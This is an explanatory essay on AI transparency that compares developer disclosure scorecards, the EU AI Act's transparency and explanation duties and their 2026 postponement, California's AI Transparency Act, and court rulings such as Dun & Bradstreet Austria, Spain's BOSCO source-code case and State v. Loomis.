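### Open weights

Developers can go further and publish a model's weights. Other developers can then run the model on their own computers, study its internal workings and adapt it. Their copy stays the same until they change it, so they also avoid silent updates. But the weights are a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which books, websites or private messages the model learned from.

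*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on what their developers disclose about this first stage of training, using 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI companies. The 27 releases with open weights but little else averaged 5.19 out of 24. The 14 whose developers had also shared substantial training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16.07. Part of this gap results from how the groups were defined, because the criteria reward some of the same things that define the second group.

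When Islam and Zaman compared releases with their predecessors, scores fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in six. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the sources of its training data and the share that came from each, but the reports on later versions gave only broader descriptions. None of the 41 releases adequately reported how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model. If the training data included the test questions, the model's score may reflect memorization more than ability, so this gap matters even to the developers for whom the documents are written.

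### What the transparency index measures

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a company one point for each indicator it meets out of 100, on subjects from training data and computing to how people use the finished model. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition scored 41 on average, 17 points lower than in 2024 but four higher than in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest at 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

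The 17-point drop reflects changes to the index as well as growing secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) left only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, and many of the changes made the index stricter. A vague description of a model's abilities used to earn a point, but a company now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive, including AI21 Labs, which published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

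Companies were more willing to publish information that reflected well on their models. Twelve of the 13 companies released tests of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that test scores help sell a model, while a record of its risks could encourage lawsuits.

Other scorecards give quite different results. xAI reached about 80% in the assessment by Mamirov and colleagues, which gives 45% of the marks for safety evaluations and critical risks. The Stanford index devotes about a third of its points to the data, computing and other resources behind a model, where xAI disclosed almost nothing. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about documentation under the AI Act, and they averaged 64.1%. A percentage for transparency therefore means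 little without the list of questions. None of the Stanford index's 100 indicators covers whether someone can get the reasons for a decision about them, so the refused credit card customer would learn nothing about his case even from a perfect score. This omission is reasonable in an index of companies that build general-purpose models, but a bank could easily misread a high score as evidence that its own decisions are transparent.

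### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons for withholding some information, including security, since details of a system's defences may help an attacker. But security doesn't rule out all disclosure. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google both published enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for disclosing it, though both cite security when they decline to disclose some other information.

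Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets. They spend heavily on data and computing, and may lose an advantage if competitors learn how they use them. Disclosing training data also carries a legal risk, because authors and publishers are suing over copyright and could use a list of sources as evidence. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business. But IBM probably had less to lose from disclosure than a company with a far more expensive model and a large consumer audience. It sells mainly to other businesses, which tend to want documentation, and it estimated its model's total cost at 10 million dollars.

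Privacy can limit transparency too. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in 2021. One described how research institutions could work together on genetic data without showing it to one another. Publishing the data would defeat the purpose. Another pointed out that finding out who was responsible for a failure might require sensitive information that partners were unwilling to share.

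These objections apply mainly to publishing a model, its data or its defences. They are much weaker when a claimant wants to know which income figure led to a refusal, although an office that looks for fraud may reasonably keep some of its criteria secret.

Developers also often lack a precise instruction. Sanderson and colleagues argue that existing principles focus on users and affected people, and that developers have few useful design specifications for putting those principles into practice. The Australian principles they studied include explaining what a system is doing and why, but don't specify how detailed the explanation should be or how to test it. Mamirov and colleagues add that model cards, datasheets, system cards and new regulations all call for different content. Without a precise instruction, engineers will tend to answer the questions they themselves would ask. An instruction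 such as "Show the claimant the income figure we used, and who can correct it" would give them something different to build and a way to test it.

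## What regulators require under the name of transparency

A regulator has to apply the same rule to thousands of companies. Its inspectors can check whether a company wrote a particular document, got the facts right and gave it to the right people, but they can't easily check whether the company has "been transparent". Regulators therefore tend to split the principle into duties that each belong to a named party and leave something to inspect, such as a manual, a notice or a log.

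The EU's AI Act follows this pattern, especially for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already fall under safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, if a provider has no technical documentation available for a high-risk system, the authority can treat this as "formal non-compliance", set a deadline and eventually have the system withdrawn from the market. A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

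Regulators can also look beyond a developer's documents. An authority can order changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can test those models and request their source code. Such investigations take time and expertise, so regulators will probably decide most cases from the documents.

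### Who owes what to whom

The AI Act's recitals explain the law's aims but create no duties of their own. Recital 27, which draws on the expert group's 2019 guidelines, describes transparency broadly to include traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with AI, telling deployers what a system can and can't do, and informing affected people of their rights. The Act's articles divide these aims among different organisations.

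Suppose a hospital uses software to rank the CVs of people applying for nursing jobs. A software firm built the product on another company's general-purpose language model and added a chat window where applicants answer questions about their experience. Applicants see a single online form, but the hospital, the software firm and the model's provider all have transparency duties.

Article 53 requires the model's developer to keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see, and to give the software firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The applicant could read this summary, but it wouldn't explain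 the hospital's decision.

The software firm owes the hospital information. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to understand what its results mean and use them properly. The firm must supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, human oversight, maintenance and how to interpret the logs. An inspector can check the instructions against the article's list, but some items are conditional. The firm must always describe the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. It has to describe features that help explain an output, performance for particular groups, and the data only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". The hospital may need these conditional items to answer a rejected applicant.

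As the deployer, the hospital must tell applicants that they are subject to the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires this of organisations that use an Annex III system to make decisions about people or to help make them. A clear sentence on the application form would probably be enough. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The hospital must keep any logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, so the records may no longer exist if an applicant complains a year later.

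Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people when they encounter deepfakes, emotion recognition, or software that categorizes them by physical features. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. The provider of the hospital's chat window must therefore make sure users know it is AI, unless this is already obvious.

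Only Article 86 gives the applicant a right to something like reasons. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, except one for critical infrastructure. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

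The article sets no deadline or format for the explanation and does not require the hospital to reconsider. The hospital might write, "Our software ranked all applications, and yours was not among the best matches." This describes the software's role but gives the applicant almost nothing to dispute. A more useful answer would be, "The software ranked you 61st of 80, mainly because it found no intensive-care certificate in your CV." An applicant who had attached the certificate could point out the mistake.

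The table sets out these duties. Where it gives two dates, the earlier applies to Annex III systems and the later to AI in regulated products.

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What would count as compliance | Does it reach affected people? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 27 | Nobody | Nobody in particular | Nothing, because it only guides interpretation | As an aim only | No date |
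| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Correct, clear instructions with the required contents | No | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, workplace notice | Employer | Workers and their representatives | A notice before first use | **Yes**, but only a notice | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, decision notice | Deployer of an Annex III system | People subject to its decisions | A notice that the system is in use | **Yes**, but only a notice | 2 December 2027 |
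| Article 50, provider duties | Provider | People who interact with AI or encounter its content | A notice in the interface and marks that software can detect | Only if they also use the system or see the content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by older systems) |
| Article 50, deployer duties | Deployer | People exposed to emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes or certain texts | A notice or visible label | **Partly**, when software assesses their emotions or physical features | 2 August 2026 |
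| Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | Technical documentation, information for builders and a published training summary | No, apart from the public summary | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | Deployer of an Annex III system | An affected person who asks | A clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | **Yes**, with an explanation | 2 August 2026, though it may have little effect before December 2027 |

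### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. Technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the 2026 date would raise costs too much.

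Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled, but providers of systems already on the market that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to mark content generated before August.

High-risk systems that are already on the market when their rules start to apply will fall under the EU AI Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. As amended, the Act applies this exemption to a type and model of system rather than to individual copies. A firm that lawfully sells one copy of a CV-ranking system before December 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A private hospital could buy that system in 2029 and still have no duty under the Act to tell applicants about it. Developers update software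 often, so the exemption may not last long, but much will depend on which changes authorities consider significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The amendment's effect on Article 86 is harder to work out. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and neither its wording nor its date of application changed. Formally, then, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

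But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. If a rejected applicant asked for an explanation today, the hospital could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could answer that Annex III already lists recruitment systems, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

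The hospital seems to have the stronger argument, because the exemption for older systems limits the whole Act and not just the postponed sections. Every Annex III system now in use will count as an older system in December 2027, so Article 86 will probably have little effect before then. A court could disagree. The duty to tell applicants about the system also doesn't start until December 2027, so many of them may not know before then that there is anything to ask about.

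### How strong is the right to an explanation?

Even when Article 86 takes full effect, it will apply only where no other EU law provides the same right. Data protection law already gives people a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the article's practical impact may be limited for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

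Enforcement may also be weaker than for the other duties. The Act lists the breaches that carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The list includes breaches of Article 50 and of the deployer's duties in Article 26, but not of Article 86. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, so a hospital that refuses to explain a decision could still face one, but the amount may vary by country. The AI Office can fine companies for breaches outside the list, but it supervises only certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so most hospitals and banks will answer to national authorities.

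Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to one of these authorities. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article on complaints does not require it to decide whether the applicant should have got the job. This fits the regulator's reading, in which a complaint is mainly evidence about a company's conduct.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that an explanation should tell people what the system is for, which of their data it used, and how it turned that data into a result. It should also let them see whether the deployer broke the law, for example by having no effective human oversight. BEUC would like deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain. It warns that without clear guidelines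 the right to explanation could become "a purely formal obligation".

BEUC campaigned for Article 86, and some of its proposals go further than the text. The article gives people a right to obtain an explanation, which suggests they have to ask for it. It mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and an explanation could cover both without revealing anything about the quality of the training data. But BEUC is right that the wording needs guidance. The Act lists several subjects on which the Commission should issue guidelines, including Articles 13, 26 and 50. Article 86 isn't among them, although the list is not exhaustive.

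### Guidelines and a code for Article 50

Article 50 already has much more guidance, which companies need because the Act doesn't define its criteria for machine-readable marks. The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. It planned to adopt them formally once it had the translations, and they would apply only from then. By early November, the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

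The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference. But the guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in its *EU AI Act Update*. A company can depart from them if it can show that it complies with the article another way.

A separate code of practice gives more practical instructions. According to Faegre Drinker, it generally asks providers to mark content in several layers. An image might carry both a record in its file and an invisible pattern in its pixels, so that one mark survives if somebody removes the other. Deployers visibly label deepfakes and certain texts, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that the code includes a set of icons for these labels.

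The code is voluntary, and following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the law. An inspector can still find that a provider that signed the code doesn't comply if its marks disappear whenever someone resizes an image. The inspector can test this with software, but testing whether viewers notice an icon or understand it is harder. A company's file could be complete without evidence on either.

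### California's AI Transparency Act

A law can also have "transparency" in its title but cover only one of the practices the word describes. California's SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. TechInformed reports that it applies to publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. Its duties cover images, video and audio, but not text.

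The *California AI Transparency Act* requires providers to offer the public a free tool for checking content, let users add a visible label to what they create, and embed hidden information in the content. According to the compliance company TrustArc, this information includes the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A violation can cost $5,000 a day.

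These duties are easy to assign and check, but they do not cover decisions about people. If a hospital's software rejected a Californian's application, the Act would not help the applicant find out why. A legislative digest published by CalMatters describes the law more precisely than its title does, saying that it "generally regulates provenance data disclosure", or disclosure of where content came from.

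The bill became narrower in the legislature, but its title stayed the same. An early version required the checking tool to cover text as well, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That version's tool would tell people only whether content came from the provider's own system. A person who uploaded a fake picture made with a competitor's product could therefore get a negative result and wrongly conclude that the picture was real.

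### Does the label "transparency law" mislead?

One criticism of such labels is that they make a narrow duty look like the whole principle. When a legislature passes a "transparency act", voters may assume it has dealt with transparency, and companies may believe that compliance makes their systems transparent. A provider of image software could truthfully advertise that it complies with California's AI Transparency Act while publishing nothing about its training data or its model's faults.

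The AI Act's headings create a similar risk. "Transparency" is in the headings of Article 13, which serves deployers, and Article 50, which mainly requires notices and marks. Article 86 comes closest to answering the rejected applicant's question, but its heading uses "right to explanation" instead. In August 2026 the law firm Goodwin told clients in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* that the Act's transparency obligations "are now in force". The firm meant Article 50 and explained the delay to the high-risk rules in the same alert, but a bank manager who read only the headline could easily think that the rules for credit scoring had started too.

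Based on the texts of these laws, legislators could answer that Article 50 responds to particular dangers. The Commission names misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among them. A notice or a mark is a reasonable remedy when people may not realise that a voice or a video is artificial. The heading of Article 50 also limits it to "certain AI systems", and other articles cover documentation and explanations. Companies could interpret a general duty to "be transparent" as they liked, and authorities would struggle to prove a breach.

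This is a good defence of narrow duties but a weaker one of broad names. California could have required the same labels under a title such as "AI Content Disclosure Act". Legislators there have already considered renaming the checking tool. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 1000, a 2026 bill that proposed changing "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool", a more accurate name.

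The EU has a better case for using the broad word "transparency", because the AI Act as a whole covers more of the principle. For now, though, the duties in force mostly concern AI-generated content and general-purpose models, and most of the requirements for notices and explanations to affected people do not apply yet. A survey could estimate how many people the word misleads by asking what they would expect from a company that complies with a "transparency act" and comparing their answers with the company's actual duties. Companies could avoid much of the confusion by naming the article they comply with.

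## What judges ask of an algorithmic decision

A judge who hears a complaint about an automated refusal has to find out why it happened and whether the law allowed it. A complete set of technical documents may satisfy an inspector without answering either question. Judges therefore tend to read transparency as a demand for reasons specific enough for the affected person to dispute and the court to check. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "Our system counted the loan you repaid in 2021 as unpaid."

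Some judges also use algorithms in their own work. In parts of the United States, software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and a judge sees the result before deciding whether to release the defendant. That judge is an end-user and has to decide how far to trust the score, whereas a judge reviewing a credit refusal has to decide whether the lender was entitled to rely on one.

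In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't explain an algorithmic decision to a customer just by giving her the algorithm. In September Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of its benefits software, because a description was not enough.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer whom the court records call CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires this when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that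 because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her any more than it already had.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than her score and that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR, and the ruling became final. The company still gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough, so CK went to court again.

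The Vienna Administrative Court now had to specify what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. It appointed an expert, who proposed disclosing the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether its account was accurate. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

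The judges in Luxembourg began with the word "meaningful", which varies in sense across the EU's official languages. The Dutch version of the GDPR uses a word for "useful", the Romanian a word for "relevant", and the Spanish a word that stresses the information's importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary instead of choosing one. It then considered why people need the information. They have a right to contest a fully automated decision, and they can't make full use of that right if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

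The Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet could not meet this duty with a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It also could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one it had described to CK, it would have to explain the difference. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

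The word "actually" matters because Dun & Bradstreet's first account, though short and fairly easy to follow, apparently described a different result from the one that lost CK her contract. A customer may have no way to notice the mismatch if the score looks plausible. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, so someone in CK's position may still need an authority or a court to confirm that a simple explanation is true.

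The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so its ruling did not settle exactly what CK should receive. The ruling also affects other companies. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body to draw its attention to the judgment.

### Who decides what is secret?

Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, a common defence. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about their data if it would reveal a trade secret, so a company could avoid explaining anything by calling its scoring method secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs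 both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

Suppose a credit agency refuses to tell an applicant the weights in its formula. A judge could read them in confidence and find that the applicant's address lowered her score more than anything else. The judge might then order the agency to tell the applicant this while keeping the exact weights secret. She could dispute the address or argue that the agency had no right to use it, and competitors still could not copy the formula.

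This procedure prevents companies from deciding alone what their customers may know, but the applicant has to argue about information she can't see and rely on a judge who may not understand it. The Vienna court needed an expert just to work out what to ask for. Smaller claims may not justify that expense, and CK's contract was worth 120 euros a year.

### The source code of a Spanish benefits program

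Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, known as the social bonus. Since 2017 the electricity companies have checked applications with BOSCO, government software that compares the applicant's details with official records and returns a green or red flag. The company has to follow the result. If the flag is red because the applicant doesn't meet the requirements, neither the company nor the applicant learns which requirement wasn't met.

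Rejected applicants contacted Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions. One was a retired widow who qualified even if her income was above the usual limit, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article from FSFE, which campaigns for free software. The article also reports that about 1.5 million people received the discount after the new checks, down from 2.4 million before them, while an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. These figures don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused, because the rules had become stricter and some eligible people may never have applied.

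In 2018 Civio asked the government for BOSCO's source code. Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts agreed with the council. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the council had changed its view on such requests and withdrawn, leaving the government to defend the refusal.

The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that releasing it would endanger public security. A ministry official warned that attackers could search the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to get sensitive information, such as whether an applicant had suffered gender violence, or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers.

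Spain's Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, dated 11 September 2025. It accepted that copyright protected BOSCO, but reasoned that copyright mainly rewards creators and helps them recover their investment, whereas the state had created this program to carry out a public task, not to compete in a market. On security, the government's expert had written that publishing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. The judges reasoned that if this were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. They also noted that BOSCO's code contained no personal data, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

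The judges weighed these risks against the interests of people who might lose help with their bills. BOSCO's decisions were automated and came without reasons, so errors were hard to detect, and a single error could affect everyone in the same situation. No independent authority supervised such programs. The ministry had described what BOSCO was supposed to do, but the judges held that Civio needed the code to check "exactly and in detail" whether the program followed the law.

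A program's description could differ from its code. In a hypothetical case, the description correctly states that certain pensioners qualify whatever their income, but the code rejects anyone above the income limit before it reaches the rule for pensioners. Someone who read only the description would think the program was lawful.

### Did anyone need the code?

Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, welcomes the judgment but thinks the court got an important fact wrong. BOSCO applies fixed legal requirements and has no discretion. An applicant can therefore show that the program made a mistake by proving that she meets those requirements, without reading the code. He considers it more serious that refusals came without reasons and that no official checked them. He compares source code to a string of signs that an average citizen can't understand,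 and argues that access to it can't make up for missing reasons.

This is convincing for a single applicant, at least one who knows the rules and has the right papers, but less so for an organisation that wants to know whether the program treats everyone correctly. Applicants who don't realise they qualify will never complain, and complaints can't show that the rest of the program is sound. Still, Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that the group had found significant errors in BOSCO by 2019, six years before it won the right to the code. Documents and complaints were evidently enough to find some mistakes, but the code offers a way to look for the others.

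As Tahirí Moreno's criticism also shows, the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code but did not order anyone to give the widow a reason or reconsider her application. The court said that public authorities must explain their algorithms in an understandable way, but Civio's case was about access to public information, so the judges had no individual refusal to correct.

### Why the two rulings don't conflict

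One court held that disclosing an algorithm was not enough and the other required disclosure, but the courts were responding to parties with different aims. CK wanted to know why a company had rated her a bad risk so that she could dispute the rating. Civio, which had not applied for a discount itself, wanted to know whether a public program followed the law for everyone who had.

The two remedies serve different needs. If CK had received Dun & Bradstreet's source code, she would probably have needed an expert to work out what it meant for her. A clear explanation of why the widow was refused would have helped Civio understand her case, but Civio could not have used it to check how BOSCO treated large families. The Tribunal Supremo held that the GDPR's duty to explain is not the same as a duty to release source code, but does not rule one out.

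The rulings also rest on different laws. Civio used a right to information held by public authorities, which CK could not have used against a private credit agency. But an applicant whom BOSCO refuses may be able to use the GDPR, as CK did. Tahirí Moreno reports that Spain's data protection authority penalised the ministry over BOSCO for failing to tell people about the automated decision, guarantee them human intervention or assess the program's impact on data protection. He thinks a program that only applies fixed rules isn't AI under the AI Act, so the Act's right to an explanation would not help applicants, but another Spanish legal scholar disagrees.

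For a single benefits program, the government may therefore need to give each refused applicant an understandable reason and give the source code to those who check the whole system. The Supreme Court suggested that the government could attach conditions to releasing the code, such as forbidding Civio to pass it on or use it for other purposes, or requiring Civio to keep it confidential. But strict confidentiality could make public scrutiny less useful, since an organisation that finds an error needs to be able to describe it.

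The BOSCO ruling applies only in Spain, and courts elsewhere have taken a different view. FSFE describes a Dutch case in which a volunteer sought the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates and lost. Much less depends on that app than on BOSCO, so the cases are not closely comparable. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing new requests in Spain based on the judgment, and that its priorities include algorithms in social security and public employment services.

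### A secret score at sentencing

An American court, the Wisconsin Supreme Court, had accepted much more secrecy in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge saw a report with scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, which rated Loomis as a high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated its method of calculating the scores as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging their accuracy.

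The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information used in his scores, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the decision. It let judges keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the scores are based on groups and not on the individual, and that some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders unfairly.

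Loomis could correct a wrong date or a conviction that wasn't his, but he couldn't find out how the program had turned correct information into a high score. Dun & Bradstreet, by contrast, would have to explain that step to CK. The GDPR doesn't apply to criminal sentences, so Loomis would not necessarily have won in Europe. Even so, a customer would learn more about a decision on a 10-euro phone contract than a defendant would about a score used at his sentencing. The best argument for the Wisconsin court is that a human judge made the decision and had to give reasons for it. The strength of that argument depends on how much the score influenced the judge, which is hard for anyone else to know.

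The warnings also have a practical weakness. A judge can learn from them to be cautious, but not whether a particular score is too high or too low, or by how much. The judge might respond by ignoring the score, or by relying on it as before.

Other American judges have been less willing to accept secrecy. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the police had used face recognition to help find a robbery suspect. A New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence was entitled to information about the software, including its error rates. Arteaga had not yet been tried, and his lawyers needed the information to question how the police had come to suspect him.

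### How eight judges read an explanation

Judges can be shown how a tool arrives at its recommendation in the case before them, rather than given a general warning. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested this in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* with eight sitting state judges, four from a Mountain state and four from a Southwestern state. They had been judges for 16.4 years on average, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine facts about a defendant, such as age, pending charges and earlier failures to appear in court, to produce two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a warning flag for violence. A local framework converts these into a recommendation about release.

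The researchers created realistic cases from the records of a county in Iowa and gave the defendants invented names and personal details. Each judge read a case with the tool's recommendation, which ranged from A (least restrictive) to F (most restrictive), and thought aloud while making a decision. The researchers then showed the judge counterfactual explanations and asked whether the decision should change. In one case, one more missed court date would have raised the recommendation from A to B, and another pending charge would have raised it to C. The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted about an hour, and the judges completed 4.4 cases on average.

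The counterfactuals were meant to show how sensitive the tool was. If one old missed court date makes the difference between a monthly phone call and electronic monitoring, a judge might look into that date or trust the recommendation less. But all eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. One looked at a defendant with two missed court dates, saw a counterfactual with one, and thought the record had changed. The judges were especially confused when some changes would have made the recommendation stricter and others more lenient. One asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

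After the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges generally ignored the counterfactuals. They saw their job as deciding about the actual person, and considered a conviction he didn't have irrelevant. For the second group of four, the researchers added a live presentation on what counterfactuals are and how a judge could use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea correctly, but they still made the same mistake and then ignored the counterfactuals too.

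Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges often reason about hypotheticals, such as whether an accident would have happened if a driver had been more careful, but these change an action in the events under dispute. The counterfactuals in the study altered the defendant's past record, which he could no longer change, and the researchers wanted the judges to draw a conclusion about the tool. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare judges with people who had no legal training. The question may also have contributed to the confusion. If someone shows a judge new information and asks whether the decision should change, the judge could naturally assume that something about the case has changed.

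The judges may have been right to keep their decisions, because an explanation can usefully confirm that a recommendation is reasonable. One judge felt "more firmly convinced" after seeing the counterfactuals. Another said that a large jump in the recommendation after one small change would raise doubts about "the underlying math", the kind of response the researchers had hoped for. The initial misreading is more worrying, since a judge could detain someone because of a conviction that existed only in an explanation.

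Eight volunteers from two states are too few to show how common these reactions are among judges in the United States or elsewhere. They worked on invented cases with one tool and one way of presenting counterfactuals, without lawyers to question or a defendant whose freedom was at stake. Since all eight made the same mistake, it is unlikely to be rare, and designers have good reason to test explanations on judges before introducing them. But the study doesn't show that a different layout or longer training would fail to prevent it.

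The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested a similar format in CK's case, saying that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The American study doesn't refute this, because its judges had to decide what to do with a defendant, while CK wants to know what counted against her. A hypothetical change to her own data could point to an error or to something she can improve. The Court had no evidence on whether applicants understand such explanations better than the eight judges did.

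Counterfactuals may also be more useful to judges reviewing a system than to judges using one. Yacoby and colleagues mention employment discrimination cases, in which a court may have to ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about someone of a different race or gender. If a credit agency's software rejects a woman's application and accepts an otherwise identical one from a man, the judge can use the comparison as evidence of what the software did to her, and doesn't need to imagine a different applicant to decide her future.

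## What people affected by a decision want to know

A judge who reviews an automated decision has a case file and two parties to question. The person it affects often has only a letter, and has to work out what to do about it. Suppose an employment office refuses a job-seeker a place on a training course after a program has rated her chances of finding work. She may have five questions, and in this invented case the office could answer each of them briefly:

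- Did you use AI on me? "A program estimated your chances of finding work, and your counsellor saw the result."
- What about me counted? "Your 14 months without a job lowered the score most."
- Who is responsible? "Your counsellor made the decision and could have overruled the program."
- Was it fair? "We check every year whether older applicants get fewer places. The latest results are on our website."
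- What can I do now? "If the dates are wrong, send us proof by 30 June. You can also ask another counsellor to decide again."

She can use all five answers without knowing how the program calculates its scores.

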